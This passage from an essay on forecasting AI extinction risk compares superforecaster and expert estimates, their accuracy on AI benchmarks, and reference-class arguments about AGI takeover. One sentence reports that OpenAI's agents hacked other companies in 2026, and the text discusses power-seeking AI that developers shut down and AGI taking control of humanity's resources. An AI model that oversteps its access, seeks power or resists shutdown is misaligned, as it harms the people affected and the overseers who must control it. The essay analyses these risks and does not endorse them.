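These rankings are fragile. The top score among the 2030 questions comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that answer, the question's average score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the nine-fold advantage would shrink to roughly six-fold. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

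The study is more useful for showing that no single event would bring the groups much closer together. On average, the superforecasters initially put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%. If developers shut down a power-seeking AI, the superforecasters' estimate would rise to about 0.6% and the experts' to about 24%. Whether this has happened might be settled before 2050, because OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in 2026, though people could dispute whether OpenAI's response counts as shutting down an AI.

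Seven of the superforecasters also considered combinations of four bad events. If all four happened, their average estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, still below the experts' initial estimate.

McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would. This wouldn't show whose estimate of extinction was right.

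### How forecasters have done on AI so far

Some of the tournament's other questions already have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
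|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events are far from independent, because the same general improvement in language models lies behind all of them. Treated as a single event with the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

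Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, weapons and energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The participants' combined forecast was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the current trend.

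These forecasters also overestimated at least one technology, direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. They expected it to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as it did.

The institute's expert panel made a similar mistake about AI more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three different ones between them. The experts still underestimated AI progress, but the leap was smaller than the percentages suggest.

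More worried forecasters have done better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, a little too high on one, and too low on the other two, by as much as 20 percentage points.

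The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. But they expected the American public to become far more concerned about technology than it did.

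### Does being wrong about speed mean being wrong about danger?

Errors about benchmarks are mainly evidence about timeline forecasts. Such errors can show that a group expects AGI too late, but the group could still be right about what happens after AGI arrives.

A group that corrects its timeline may also still forecast a low total risk. If the tournament's superforecasters became certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their forecast of extinction by 2100 would rise only to 1%, the figure they already gave on that assumption. To come close to the worried experts' forecast, they would also have to believe that AGI is more dangerous than they now think.

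The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. This also weakens the case for trusting the people with the best reciprocal scores, who gave low estimates of those risks. If their estimates were low because they were generally better forecasters, the people who were most accurate on the short-range questions should have given low estimates too. But there were only 38 short-range questions, many of them about subjects other than AI, so they are a weak test of judgement about AI.

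Similarly, in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected the most advanced AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still expect a long wait if they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work.

Still, errors about the speed of AI progress can affect forecasts of r(t). A forecaster may give a low conditional risk because they imagine AGI arriving in the 2060s, after decades of safety research and new laws. If that timeline is wrong, their estimate no longer applies, and they need to give a new one for an arrival in 2028. Faster progress than they predicted could also be a sign of a faster takeoff. The experts and superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics might also underestimate its ability to do harm, although nobody has shown that the two errors are correlated.

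### Reference classes and very low estimates

Forecasters often start with how frequently an outcome has occurred in a set of similar cases, called a reference class. Freitas-Groff tried this for superhuman AGI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). His starting estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

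| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that go extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
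| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

No past invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate for inventions depends on a statistical convention. Freitas-Groff assumes a starting probability equivalent to adding one imaginary invention and half an extinction to the historical record. If there have been ten threatening inventions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%, but if there have been eighty, it is 0.6%. The result therefore depends on which inventions count as threatening. The record is also limited as evidence because anyone alive to examine it would find no past human extinctions.

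Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can pick a class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on. High estimates rely heavily on what humans did to other animals. He also found that AGI would be much more likely to take control of a large share of humanity's resources than to kill everyone. None of the classes shows whether a later arrival would be safer.

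People who give very low estimates have good arguments too. Participants in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to find them. They expected humans to defend themselves, and noted that AI could improve security as well as weaken it and that an AI might look for resources in space. Some also thought that people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems because the danger was obvious.

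Low estimates have also done fairly well on ordinary questions. Assuming that nothing would change worked well in the tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. But these results do little to show which low forecasts are more accurate. If ten unlikely events all fail to happen, someone who gave each a 0.1% chance does only about 10% better than someone who gave each a 1% chance, measured by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that result.

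Very low estimates can also change a lot within months. Between the two surveys in the conditional trees study, one superforecaster went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think either the news during that time or working through scenarios could explain the increases.

Expecting little change is also more useful for forecasting the unconditional risk of extinction than the risk given superintelligence. It is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. But a forecaster who assumes that it will has already accepted an enormous change, and needs other reasons to forecast a low risk of extinction, such as the difficulty of reaching every last person.
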